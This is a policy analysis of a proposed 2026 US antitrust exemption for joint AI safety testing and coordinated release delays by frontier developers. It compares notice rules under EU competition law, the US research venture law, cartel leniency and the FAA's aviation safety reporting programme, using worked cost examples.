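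Section 4 lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption does not block the injunction if the companies fail to prove their defence, or if the Attorney General shows that their conduct, however well meant, is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall.

An administration worried about China might use the second ground. Suppose A and B pause training for six months and the Justice Department has evidence that Chinese developers will catch up in the meantime. The Department could argue that the pause makes China more likely to deploy a dangerous model first. Anthropic's institute similarly warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors" catch up. The Department would need evidence about both countries' models that its antitrust lawyers do not normally have, and it would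 still have to show that the pause broke ordinary antitrust law.

The Attorney General cannot stop a delay solely because it harms competition. If A and B sincerely believe that their delay reduces a covered risk, and it does not increase such risks overall, the fact that customers are losing a great deal of money is not enough to stop it.

### How A and B would fare

A and B need no notice if they only test each other's unreleased models for 21 days. They would want a short document listing the covered risks they planned to test for, a record of who saw the results, and proof that the testing team was separate. A rival trying to defeat the defence would look for an email in which someone at B discussed what A's model meant for B's launch. One such email might not be enough, but a product plan based on A's test results probably would be.

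Suppose that on 1 March they also promise not to release either model until both have passed. They should send the notice before signing, since the promise restricts them both from that day. If they don't, the promise is not protected. The testing is probably still protected, though a rival could argue that the testing and the promise were a single arrangement.

The words "until both have passed" may cause more trouble than the notice. Suppose B's model passes on 21 March, ahead of a planned 1 April launch. A's model fails because it can help design a pathogen, and A needs until 1 June to fix it. B's customers then wait 61 days for a model that has already passed. Holding back B's model has no obvious effect on the pathogen risk, but it clearly helps A, which would otherwise lose two months of sales to B. A and B could reply that if B were free to launch, A would be tempted to rush the fix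 or hide the failure. That is a serious argument, but a court could still find that protecting A's market position was a substantial purpose of the promise. A and B would face much less legal risk if each promised only to hold back its own model until that model passed.

The timing of the notice matters most in the Friday-night emergency, when A discovers the pathogen risk and B plans to launch on Monday. Suppose A calls B at 10 p.m., they agree at once to hold back both models, and they email the Department at noon on Saturday.

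The notice is late if A and B began the delay before giving it. The bill requires notice before "undertaking the proposed coordinated delay", not before agreeing to it. A and B could say that no delay began until Monday, when B's launch did not happen. A customer would answer that they were already coordinating on Friday night, and that notice of a "proposed" delay should come before they promise to delay. A and B have the stronger argument if nothing changed before they gave notice at noon on Saturday. Their argument is weak if B stopped a training run on Friday night, because that restriction started 14 hours before the notice.

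The customer might also claim that the late notice leaves the whole delay unprotected. A and B could try to fix this by cancelling their agreement, sending a new notice and agreeing again, but nobody knows whether a court would accept that. It would be far simpler to email the Department before agreeing on Friday night. A and B could tell each other about the danger before sending the email, since sharing that information needs no notice. Prior notice is easy to give when no waiting period follows it, as long as the people on the call know it is required.

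### Earlier drafts in the defence bill

Legislators often attach unrelated proposals to the bill Congress passes every year to authorise military spending. Latta tried this on 18 June, five weeks before he and Whitesides introduced H.R. 9914. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), lists much the same risks as H.R. 9914 and also requires prior notice for coordinated delay but not for testing. Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill on 13 July, according to the Congressional Record.

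The drafts differ in whom companies must notify, what the delay provision protects and who can remove the protection.

| | Latta amendment, 18 June | Schiff–Banks amendment, 13 July | Bill, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a delay goes to | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the antitrust division |
| Delay provision protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Same | Coordinating or agreeing to a delay |
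| An official's finding of bad faith | Removes the exemption | Same | Has no effect unless a court agrees |
| Ground for stopping companies that act in good faith | Official finds them "unreasonably" anticompetitive | Same | Attorney General shows that risks would rise overall |

Both amendments protected exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay, but neither expressly protected an agreement to carry one out. They also required "prior" notice, which could mean notice before the companies even discussed the idea. On Friday night, A and B might have had to email two agencies before raising the subject of B's launch. The July bill is clearer and more generous because it protects the agreement itself and requires notice only before the delay begins.

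Under the amendments, developers had no exemption if the Attorney General determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Latta's amendment gave the FTC the same power. Neither text set out a procedure or standard of proof for that decision. Developers could have followed every rule and still lost their protection, possibly for things they had already done, because an official disagreed with them. The bill moves the decision to a court, which gives developers more certainty but removes the only provision that let the government stop a sincere delay because it harmed competition too much.

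The bill also narrows the list of risks slightly. The amendments covered threats to infrastructure that affected "national economic security", which might have included a bank's commercial troubles, and the bill drops that phrase. For self-improving AI, the bill requires a "substantial" risk instead of a "reasonable" one. But it adds distillation by the four named countries to the list.

### What happened to the defence bill

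The Senate did not debate the July amendment when Schiff and Banks filed it. It was one of more than 100 proposals "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators can call them up later. The next day, a vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own bill 219 to 206 on 22 July. MeriTalk's account of that bill's technology provisions includes a programme for reporting AI incidents in the Defense Department, but no antitrust exemption.

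Schiff and Banks introduced their separate bill the following day. By September, the exemption seemed to be back in the defence bill. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report, attributed to one unnamed person, that legislators had added the Schiff–Banks text to the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before negotiations, though the headline says only that they "sought" to add one. The exemption may have been included in a draft and later removed.

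The timing was bad for the sponsors because Amodei had just asked for a waiver that would let developers slow down together. Legislators who might have accepted a measure against Chinese espionage now saw it as part of a request from the AI companies. On 30 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "No to the antitrust exemption", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He was rejecting exemptions for AI companies in general, but even a few senators who object to a short provision in a huge defence bill can easily get it removed.

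The defence bill was still unfinished at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip export restrictions to it, so its text could still change. It is unclear whether the final version will include the antitrust exemption. The American Institute of Physics' tracker entry for the separate Senate bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), lists no action after the bill's introduction. No newer draft appears to be public.

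If the Schiff–Banks bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Someone probably will, since two of the four sponsors are Democrats and Whitesides will help lead a new cross-party group of House members on AI safety. They might attach the exemption to a broader AI bill, such as the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues say that act's Democratic sponsor is rewriting it to require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI helps build new models. Those reports would give officials some of the information that the Schiff–Banks bill does not require.

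### Schnabel and Crane's case for the bill

Schnabel and Crane give the fullest defence of the bill in a Just Security article. Their Law Reform Institute advised the sponsors and supports the bill. They argue that AI developers face a collective-action problem, because a developer that takes more time to test its models falls behind the others.

They give two examples of delays that only an exemption would make safe. In the first, several American developers have equally capable new models and want to limit them to trusted customers for a while, so that Chinese companies cannot distil them. If one developer sells its model to everyone, Chinese companies can distil that one and the others' restraint achieves nothing. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. If a three-month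 joint restriction slowed distillation by three months, that delay would equal at least half of the remaining lead.

In their other example, developers want to give the government more than the 30 days of pre-release access requested in a recent executive order. If only one developer offered 90 days, it would launch two months later than its competitors. Under the bill, the developers could notify the Justice Department and all agree to 90 days.

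Both examples are plausible, but they show why the exclusive-purpose test would be hard to apply. A group of developers that limits its best models to selected customers can charge those customers more, and a business that is not selected may lose out to a competitor that is. Agreeing to 90 days of government access is less likely to cause these harms because the government is involved and the period is fixed. Congress could also require every developer to provide the 90 days of access. Felstead calls such a legal duty the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, though he thinks it is unlikely to be enacted soon.

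The bill has support from outside the industry. Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division in 2025, considers the exemption well designed to limit the risks of rivals sharing information. Her endorsement carries more weight than Google's, which also appears in the sponsors' press release, but it covers only information sharing, not delay. Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that developers that can legally warn each other "lose the excuse for staying silent", which might appeal to sceptics.

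### Are the risks too vague?

The bill relies heavily on the word "substantial" but never defines it. A model that explains textbook chemistry gives a little help to someone building a chemical weapon, and a model that corrects mistakes in a synthesis gives a lot, but most test results fall in between. The bill also requires only that AI have the "potential" to cause one of the listed harms. Almost any new frontier model has some potential to help with an offensive cyber weapon, so developers could nearly always name a covered risk.

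The broad definition is fairly harmless for testing, because nobody can know before a test whether a model is dangerous, and an exemption that depended on the answer would be useless. It is much more worrying for delay, because A and B could point to the same general potential whenever a later launch suited them both. Congress could keep the broad definition for testing and allow a delay only after a specific test result or incident. The bill takes a step in that direction by requiring the notice to describe a "specific" risk, but it does not require evidence that the risk is real.

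### What about smaller rivals?

Schnabel and Crane point out that small developers could use the exemption on the same terms as large ones. As with the British groceries orders, this helps small developers little if no large developer wants to cooperate with them. If developers A and B find a flaw that affects every model, they can fix their own models without telling developer C, which then unknowingly sells a less safe product. C could sue if it had evidence of a boycott, but A and B could reply that they never agreed to exclude anyone and just hadn't contacted C.

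Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, responded to Amodei's proposal by complaining that a small group of companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express. His objection applies more to standards that the largest developers agree among themselves, and that customers come to expect from everyone, than to a test of two models. Under the bill, the largest developers could develop such a standard without giving notice, since it would help to evaluate covered risks. A duty to share serious findings with every developer that has adequate security would help C and would burden A and B little.

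### Could developers use safety as a pretext?

Schnabel and Crane think the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". Felstead, writing before the bill was introduced, was more cautious and wanted conditions to prevent a safety exemption from being used as cover for ordinary collusion. The bill has several such conditions, but most of them work only if someone sues.

That is a particular problem for delay. The companies know why they agreed to it, but their customers may not know about the agreement. The Justice Department would learn of it from a notice that the companies wrote themselves. The bill does not require them to attach test results, report on the delay's progress or tell the Department when the delay ends. The Department could investigate under its ordinary powers, but it has no deadline for doing so and no duty to explain why it did not investigate.

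Prior notice would still catch some abuse. Executives who knowingly sign a false statement to the antitrust division take a risk, and a competitor that later sued could compare the statement with their internal emails, if the court let it see the statement. An ordinary cartel would be no more likely to notify the Department than European cartels were to notify the Commission. The companies most likely to abuse the exemption may be those with a real but minor safety concern and a much stronger commercial reason to wait.

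### Would the burden of proof still deter developers?

A defence based on purpose is expensive to prove. A and B would have to hand over emails, and their researchers and managers would have to testify about their reasons. Courts often cannot settle such questions without a trial. So an exemption that must be proved in court only partly answers Felstead's point that fear of being sued can deter companies from projects they could defend.

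The bill's defence could still greatly reduce expected damages. Suppose A and B believe they have a 90% chance of proving their purpose, and that a claimant who defeats the defence is as likely to win as it would be without the bill. For testing, that likelihood was 2%, with $300 million at stake. The defence would then cut expected damages from $6 million to $600,000. A research venture notice alone would cut them to about $2 million, and the defence and notice together would cut them to about $200,000.

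Suppose a customer suing over a joint delay has a 50% chance of winning $300 million under current law. The bill would cut expected damages from $150 million to $15 million, but a protected delay would still be riskier than unprotected testing is now. The calculation also overstates the bill's benefit, because an email that helps a customer prove its case would often defeat the defence as well.

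## Why disclose early: cartel leniency, aviation reports and safety testing

The Schiff–Banks bill would protect A and B's testing even if they told no one about it, so they would tell an authority only if they expected to gain something. Two older American programmes get people to report things they would rather keep quiet. Under the Justice Department's leniency programme, a cartel member escapes prosecution if it confesses before the other members do. Under an aviation programme, a pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can avoid a penalty by reporting the mistake within 10 days.

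### How leniency works

Companies that fix prices know they are committing a crime, so they hide the evidence, and an authority may never find it. Leniency gives each cartel member a reason to betray the others by offering immunity or a reduced penalty to a member that reports the cartel.

The Justice Department's *7-3.000*, the chapter of its manual on criminal antitrust enforcement, sets out the American rules. A company gets the best terms if it reports before the Department has begun an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. It then faces no criminal charges, provided that it:

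- reports promptly once it discovers the crime
- confesses fully, as a company and not just through a few employees
- cooperates throughout the investigation
- does its best to compensate the victims and prevent a repeat
- did not force anyone to take part, and clearly did not start or lead the cartel.

Its current directors and employees also escape charges if they cooperate. This matters a great deal to the people deciding whether to confess, because the Department typically seeks prison sentences for individuals. After an investigation begins, a company can still qualify if it is the first to do so and the Department does not yet have enough evidence to convict it, but the Department can then choose whether to protect these individuals.

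A company that finds a suspicious email may need months to work out what its salespeople agreed to, so it can ask for a "marker" to keep its place in the queue. Its lawyer tells the Department that the company has found some evidence of a crime, describes the conduct in general terms, and names the company and the industry. While the company holds the marker, no other member of the same cartel can get one. The company then gathers its evidence and receives a conditional letter. The final letter normally comes after the investigation and any prosecutions end.

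Since 2022, the Justice Department has required companies seeking leniency to report promptly, according to its *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*. Before then, it asked only that a company take "prompt and effective action" to end its own part in the cartel. A company could therefore drop out, say nothing, and confess only if an investigation seemed likely. A company that waits may now lose its chance of leniency, although the policy does not set a number of days.

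Individuals can apply for leniency on their own, and they do not have to report promptly to qualify. A company that delays therefore risks having one of its own employees, or another cartel member, report first.

### Why both firms report

Suppose two cement makers, X and Y, have fixed prices. If the authority proves the cartel existed, a firm without leniency pays a $100 million fine. The authority has a 20% chance of discovering the cartel without a confession. If both firms rush to confess, each has a 50% chance of confessing first. The table shows each firm's expected fine.

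| | Y stays silent | Y reports |
|---|---|---|
| **X stays silent** | X: $20 million; Y: $20 million | X: $100 million; Y: nothing |
| **X reports** | X: nothing; Y: $100 million | X: $50 million; Y: $50 million |

X does better by reporting, whatever Y does. Reporting cuts X's expected fine from $20 million to nothing if Y stays silent, and from $100 million to $50 million if Y reports. Y faces the same choice, so both report, and each expects to pay $30 million more than if both had stayed silent.

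The table leaves out the money the firms would make by continuing the cartel. Suppose each expects another $30 million from it. If both stay silent, each now comes out $10 million ahead on average, which is better than the zero it would get by reporting alone. X should then report only if it distrusts Y, but slight distrust is enough, because reporting is the better choice if X thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that Y will report.

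The authority's own investigations also give firms a reason to report. If the authority had a 40% chance of finding the cartel by itself, two silent firms would each be $10 million worse off on average, even after counting their profits. X should then report even if it trusts Y completely to stay silent.

### Does leniency work?

Researchers can count only the cartels that authorities discover, so they have to infer whether leniency prevents others from forming. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, built a model of cartel behaviour and applied it to the complete set of American indictments and information reports (the documents in which prosecutors set out criminal charges) from a 20-year period. If leniency helps the authority detect cartels, discoveries should jump soon after the programme starts. If it also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries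 should later fall because there are fewer left to find.

The data fit both predictions. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background note for the OECD, reports that Miller found an immediate rise in discoveries, followed by a quick fall back to their earlier level. The rise remained after he allowed for the Department's budget, the fines it imposed and the effect of the business cycle on its caseload.

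The fall in discoveries is harder to interpret than the rise, because it can mean either that there are fewer cartels or that the authority is finding a smaller share of them. Suppose there are 100 cartels and the authority finds 10% of them a year. Leniency doubles the rate, so discoveries rise from 10 to 20 a year. If discoveries later fall back to 10 and the rate is still 20%, only 50 cartels remain, and leniency has halved the number. But if the rate has also fallen back to 10%, there are still 100 cartels.

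The rate might well drop, because an authority with many confessions to handle may do less investigating of its own. Lapenta reports that Harrington and Chang (2015) found that leniency reduces the number of cartels if other enforcement stays the same, but can increase it if the authority moves too many staff to leniency cases. So there is fairly good evidence that leniency exposes cartels, and weaker evidence that it prevents them.

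Leniency uncovers the kind of cartels that the old European notification system missed. According to a review that Lapenta cites, confessions led to all but two of the European Commission's cartel investigations that ended in decisions between 2006 and 2017. Companies that expect a large fine have the most to gain from leniency.

### Falling applications and private damages

Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to Lapenta. Newer OECD figures, which cover a slightly different group of countries and exclude the United States, show a partial recovery. Applications fell by 46% in 2020, then grew for three years, including by 58% in 2023, and fell by 20% in 2024. Combining the annual changes, applications in 2024 were about 37% below their 2015 level.

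One possible cause is that a company that confesses escapes the fine but still has to pay its customers. Suppose X and Y each overcharged their customers by $40 million, and the customers sue successfully whenever a cartel comes to light. (This example again ignores the cartel's future profits, and any liability X might have for Y's share.) In an American court, X would owe $120 million in treble damages on top of its fine. If both firms stay silent, X's expected cost is 20% of $220 million, or $44 million. If X alone reports, it pays no fine but owes the $120 million, so it would keep quiet.

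Congress dealt with this problem in 2004 by limiting a successful leniency applicant's liability to actual damages, much as the research venture law does for a venture that gives notice. X would then pay $40 million if it reported, only $4 million less than it would expect to pay if it stayed silent. Without private lawsuits, reporting would save it $20 million.

European law protects applicants in other ways. They generally pay only for the harm to their own direct and indirect customers, unless the other cartel members cannot compensate the rest. Claimants also cannot obtain an applicant's leniency statement for a damages case. Even so, Lapenta notes that an applicant can be "the first and easiest target", since it seldom appeals and the decision against it becomes final sooner. The UK's competition authority has proposed freeing the first applicant from private damages altogether, but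 the European Commission firmly opposes this, according to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed*. Such a rule would raise X's gain from reporting to $44 million, but X's customers would bear the loss unless Y could pay them instead.

Private lawsuits are probably one of several causes of the decline, but how much they have contributed is uncertain. Lapenta found that applications fell in most of nine European countries that had recently made such suits easier. But in some of them the fall had started before the change, and the United States saw a similar decline without changing its rules. In a laboratory experiment by Bodnar and colleagues (2021), which Lapenta also describes, participants played competing sellers who could fix prices and then confess. They confessed less often when they also faced private damages, but the difference was not statistically significant.

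### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The American aviation programme is a closer match for safety testing because its main aim is to find out what went wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, started the programme in April 1975. Within four months it had arranged for the space agency NASA to receive the reports instead, because it thought people would report more freely if the regulator could not identify them.

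Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends to the wrong altitude. Nobody is hurt. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the pilot avoids a fine or suspension if all of the following are true:

- The violation was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in an enforcement case during the previous five years.
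- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA originally allowed only five days, according to an early report form.

NASA stamps the part of the form that has the pilot's name and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It then removes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. If the FAA later learns about the mistake from radar records, it can still rule that the pilot broke the rules, but the pilot faces no penalty after showing the receipt. The FAA cannot use the report itself against anyone. If the FAA never learns of the mistake, the pilot has lost little more than the time spent writing the report.

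Two pilots in the same cockpit can both report a mistake to NASA and both keep their licences. Reporting first brings no advantage, and a second account may help NASA understand the mistake. NASA employs pilots and retired controllers and mechanics to read the reports. It removes the names and promptly passes on warnings of urgent hazards.

The FAA reports no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management, and in 2021, 46 years after the programme began, the FAA was still running it on these terms. This suggests that pilots trust the system, but it does not show how many reports the waiver brings in, because people who have broken no rule, and so face no penalty, can also report hazards.

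### What a developer gains and loses by disclosing

A developer might make two kinds of disclosure. It might tell the antitrust agencies that it plans to test models with a competitor, or tell other developers that a test has found something dangerous, for example that its unreleased model can help design a pathogen.

The table gives rough values for developer A, in millions of dollars. The figure for legal cover comes from the earlier research venture law example, in which a notice saved A and B $4 million in expected damages. For simplicity, the table credits all of it to A. The other figures are invented, and a real developer's could be very different.

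| Effect on A | Telling the agencies about a planned test | Telling other developers about a dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cover | +4 | 0 |
| Help with a fix | 0 | +3 |
| Credit for openness | +0.5 | +2 |
| Lost secrets | −0.5 | −3 |
| Evidence for liability suits | 0 | −4 |
| Regulatory attention | −1 | −2 |
| Signal about release plans | −1 | −2 |
| **Total** | **+2** | **−6** |

Notifying the agencies of the test is worthwhile for A only because it brings legal cover. Without that cover, A would lose $2 million by giving notice. Most of the cost of notice arises because officials then know to watch A and competitors guess that A has something new to test.

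Disclosing the finding is much riskier for A. Another developer may know how to fix the problem, and customers and officials may think better of A for speaking up. But competitors also learn what A's model can do and roughly how far along it is, and a regulator may ask A to postpone the launch. If the model later helps someone hurt people, the victims' lawyers can use the disclosure to show that A knew about the danger. Without it, they could still show this from A's own records, but they would have to know what to ask for.

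The table leaves out the benefit to everyone else. Suppose A's warning prevents harm that would on average have cost other developers and the public $50 million. Disclosure then produces a net benefit of $44 million, but A is $6 million worse off and has a financial reason to keep quiet. Some companies would give a warning anyway, because their staff care about the harm or because they expect the same in return, but a law should probably not depend on that.

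### Why there is no race

Cartel members X and Y hurry to confess because only one of them can get immunity, but developers A and B have no such reason to hurry. Either can file a research venture notice on behalf of both, so A would be happy to let B file it. If both have found the same flaw, A may hope that B announces it, since A would then learn what B knows without revealing anything about its own model. A would lose some credit by staying silent, but it would not face prosecution.

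The aviation rule, which protects everyone who reports in time, makes more sense for safety testing than a race in which Congress protects only the first developer to report a danger. A race would be a mistake because a developer that found the same flaw a day later would have less reason to report it, even though its report might confirm the finding or contain a better fix.

A company applying for cartel leniency has to confess to a crime, whereas joint safety testing is usually lawful and useful. If developers had to admit wrongdoing to protect a harmless test, they would give a claimant evidence that might not otherwise exist. A notice should therefore describe only what they plan to do.

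Leniency could still apply to AI developers directly. Suppose A and B secretly agreed to hold back their next models to keep selling the old ones at high prices, and called it a safety measure. B could report the agreement and leave A to face charges. A researcher who had attended the meetings could also report it. This gives the government some chance of catching a sham that no notice would reveal. Leniency works less well when companies delay a model out of sincere concern for safety, because they may not believe they have committed a crime and it is unclear when they would have "discovered" one.

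### Waiting until someone sues

A developer may prefer to notify only if someone challenges the testing. Whether waiting is in its interest depends mainly on how much a late notice would help it.

Suppose the law gave A the same reduction in damages even if it filed its notice after a rival had sued. A would still get $4 million of legal cover, but it would pay the net $2 million cost of notifying only if it was sued. If the chance of a suit is 10%, that cost averages $200,000, so waiting is worth $3.8 million to A, compared with $2 million for notifying at the start. Almost any company would wait, and the authority would hear about very few tests. Companies with joint research agreements had much the same incentive to wait under the old European system.

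The research venture law removes most of the temptation to wait, because a notice has no effect on a suit that a rival has already filed. If A waits for a challenge before filing its notice, it loses the $4 million.

Even so, A will not file if it thinks its chance of losing is below 1%. A notice saves $200 million if A and B lose, so at a 1% chance of losing it is worth $2 million, which is what it costs A in other ways. Developers that test released models and keep prices out of the discussion might well put their chance of losing below 1%.

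Developers would be more willing to file if the agencies kept the whole notice secret. A would avoid losing secrets and sending a signal to rivals, which would cut its net cost of notifying from $2 million to $500,000. It would then file whenever its chance of losing was above 0.25%. But smaller developers would no longer learn from the public announcement that two of their largest competitors were working together.

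An exemption that requires no notice discourages developers from filing one. If A could rely on the Schiff–Banks defence, a research venture notice would save it only another $400,000 in expected damages, by the earlier figures, and would still cost it $2 million. So if the bill passed, A would probably stop filing notices under the older law, and the agencies would know less about joint testing than they do now. Congress could avoid this by giving developers that notify an extra benefit, such as a presumption that they acted in good faith. In this example, the benefit would have to be worth at least $1.6 million to A.

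### Making it safe to report a danger

Reduced antitrust damages do little to encourage A to disclose a dangerous finding, because A mostly fears claims from people its model might injure, and those claims do not arise under competition law. The aviation programme is a better source of ideas for encouraging disclosure.

Disclosing would cost A less if the developers that receive its warning had to keep it from their commercial staff, because A would lose fewer secrets and reveal less about its launch. Suppose this rule cuts the cost of lost secrets from $3 million to $1 million and removes the signal to rivals. A's loss from disclosing then falls from $6 million to $2 million. A could still earn the credit by publishing the finding after launch.

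A limit on use in lawsuits would help nearly as much. Suppose that barring claimants from using the warning itself as evidence cuts the cost in that row from $4 million to $1 million. A would still be $3 million worse off for speaking up, but with confidentiality as well, it would be $1 million better off. The limit should cover the warning but not the facts in it, so that someone hurt by A's model could still demand A's own test records. Similarly, under the aviation rule, the FAA can act on a violation it learns about from another source.

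The anonymity of aviation reports would be much harder to copy. NASA can protect pilots by removing their names because there are so many pilots. There are only a few frontier developers, and a description of what an unreleased model can do might be enough to identify its developer. A reporting scheme for AI developers would have to rely on legal limits on what recipients may do with the information.

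Who receives the report would also matter. Antitrust lawyers don't have the skills to fix a model, and A might be reluctant to report to a regulator that could block its launch, much as the FAA feared that pilots would be reluctant to report to it. A technical body without enforcement powers seems the best equivalent of NASA, although A should also be able to call B directly in an emergency.

Some of the aviation programme's exclusions would suit AI too. If the model had already hurt someone, an ordinary investigation should follow, as it does after an air accident. The exclusion for deliberate violations would need more care. A and B test for dangerous capabilities on purpose, but neither intends its model to have them, so the waiver should depend on whether the developer meant to create the danger, not whether it meant to run the test.

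### Why a deadline matters more for a finding

A warning about a model may lose much of its value within days, whereas evidence about an old cartel can still be useful years later. If B hears about the pathogen risk before launch, it can fix its model first. If B hears a month after launch, many people will have already used the model, and if B has let anyone download it, B cannot recall the copies.

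A, however, has an incentive to delay. Once A has launched its model, rivals can see what it does, so disclosing the finding reveals less. Suppose A launches a month after the discovery and has no legal protection. Waiting until launch cuts its loss from disclosing from $6 million to $2 million, but it also cuts the benefit of the warning to everyone else from $50 million to perhaps $20 million. A developer considering only its own finances would still prefer not to disclose, but if it had to disclose eventually, it would wait until after launch.

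Legal protection without a deadline only partly solves this. With confidentiality and the limit on lawsuits, A gains $1 million whether it reports now or in a month (assuming it still needs help with the fix), so it has no financial reason to hurry. If the limit on lawsuits applies only to reports made within 10 days, a late report costs A $2 million, so it should report on time.

Ten days is still too long if B launches on Monday, but a much shorter deadline may not give researchers time to check whether a surprising test result is a mistake. The leniency marker suggests a solution. A could send a two-sentence warning within 24 hours, saying what kind of danger it suspects and which sort of model might have it, and supply the details within 10 days. Unlike a leniency marker, the warning should not stop anyone else from reporting the same danger.

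### Disclosing the agreement and disclosing the finding

A notice about joint testing and a warning about a dangerous model need different rules. The notice identifies for a competition authority who is working together, what they are working on, and the limits on what they exchange. It can contain very little technical detail, and A and B can prepare it before they start. A warning is useful mainly because of its technical detail, and developers can't plan when they will need to give one.

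A research venture notice and a public safety report cannot substitute for each other. Suppose A and B sign their agreement on 1 March and discover the pathogen risk on 12 March. They have until 30 May to file the notice, which is soon enough for the antitrust agencies but 79 days after the discovery. Even a notice filed on 1 March would not have warned anyone about the pathogen. If they publish the finding on 13 March, they must still file the notice to get the lower damages, because a public report about a model is not a notice to the agencies.

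A legislature could protect joint testing only if the developers share every dangerous finding. This would give the public something in return for the exemption, but it could also discourage testing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the test finds something dangerous, and disclosing it costs A $6 million. The duty to share then costs A $1.8 million on average, nearly all of the $2 million it gains from giving notice, and A could avoid that cost by not running the test. If the law also made warnings confidential and limited their use in lawsuits, disclosure would be worth $1 million to A, and the duty would no longer discourage it from testing.

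## Before or after: the regimes compared for joint safety testing

The table sets the seven regimes side by side. "Anyone" includes rivals, customers, states and federal agencies.

| Regime | When companies tell the authority | What protection follows, and from when | Who can still sue | If notice is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification system, 1962–2004 | Before any exemption, though joint research could wait | No Commission fines from filing; exemption from filing at the earliest, or from the agreement for joint research | Rivals and customers, until the Commission grants the exemption | The days before filing stay exposed, except for joint research |
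| EU research block exemption | Never | Full exemption from the day of the agreement | Anyone, but the suit fails if the agreement meets the conditions | No notice required |
| US research venture law | Within 90 days after signing | Actual instead of treble damages, in suits filed after publication or after 30 days | Anyone | Treble damages probably remain |
| US review letters and advisory opinions | Before starting | A statement of what the agency intends on that date | Anyone, including the agency if it changes its mind | The agency normally refuses to answer |
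| US cybersecurity act | Never | Full exemption from the first exchange, while the act is in force | Anyone, but the suit fails if the exchange fits the definitions | No notice required |
| Pandemic exemptions | Britain: within 14 days. Australia and US section 708: before starting | Britain: full, from the date of the agreement. Australia: full, from the decision. Section 708: a defence, once officials approve | Anyone, over conduct outside the terms | Britain: apparently no protection. Australia and section 708: earlier days stay exposed |
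| US bill of July 2026 | Testing: never. Delay: before it begins | A full defence from the first day, if the companies prove their purpose | Anyone, but the suit fails if the defence succeeds; the Attorney General can sometimes still stop the conduct | Delay before the notice has no protection, and perhaps the rest has none either |

Lawmakers have required notice when they have given competitors ready-made protection for limiting supply, as in the pandemic measures and the July bill. The two regimes that never require notice, the European block exemption and the American cybersecurity act, do not protect such limits. Joint testing without a promise to delay release is more like the conduct those two regimes cover, which is a reason to exempt it without notice.

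Protection also tends to be stronger where the permitted conduct is narrower. The British groceries order listed eight activities and stopped private suits over them, while the research venture law covers almost any joint research but reduces damages by only two-thirds. The July bill instead offers a full defence for a broad range of conduct and relies on the companies' purpose to exclude abuse.

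Penalties for late filing differ sharply between the regimes. Under the old European system, filing a day late left an agreement without protection for one more day. Under the research venture law, it could cost developers A and B $200 million. A rule for AI could copy the European approach, so that researchers who miss a deadline lose protection only for the days before they file.

### Why unclear law can stop a good test

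Richard Craswell and John Calfee, two scholars of law and economics, showed in 1986 that companies may stay well clear of a legal line if they can't tell where a court will draw it. Each step back lowers the chance of a wrongful punishment. (Uncertainty can also embolden companies, because one that crosses the line may get away with it.)

Suppose a joint test is worth $3 million to A and B and $10 million to everyone else. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of losing meant expected damages of $6 million, so A and B would drop a test worth $13 million in total. If they file a research venture notice, their expected damages fall to about $2 million, and the test is worth running for them.

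In 2013 the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer described this kind of remedy in general terms. If courts make mistakes, it can be better to set safety standards in advance and exempt companies that comply from some or all later liability. Their argument applies when the public gains more from an activity than the companies do, as it usually does with safety testing. But lower damages would also encourage A and B to run a test whose real purpose was to learn each other's launch dates, so an authority still has to look for such tests.

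In *European competition policy modernization*, Loss, Malavolti and colleagues modelled the European Union's move from notification to self-assessment. They found that self-assessment, in which the authority checks agreements afterwards, is best when the authority seldom makes mistakes, and that notification is best when it often does. The second result is surprising because notification gives an error-prone authority more to decide. It is probably explained by self-assessment's reliance on the fear of punishment, which deters harmful agreements only if the authority usually punishes those agreements.

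Competition authorities would probably make mistakes about joint safety testing. One antitrust expert quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thinks the agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition. The model therefore gives some support to a notice requirement while joint testing is new. The model also fits the European history fairly well, because the Commission gave up notification only after 35 years of decisions had shown companies where the limits were. A legislature could do the same faster by requiring notice for three years and then dropping it for the kinds of testing that had caused no trouble.

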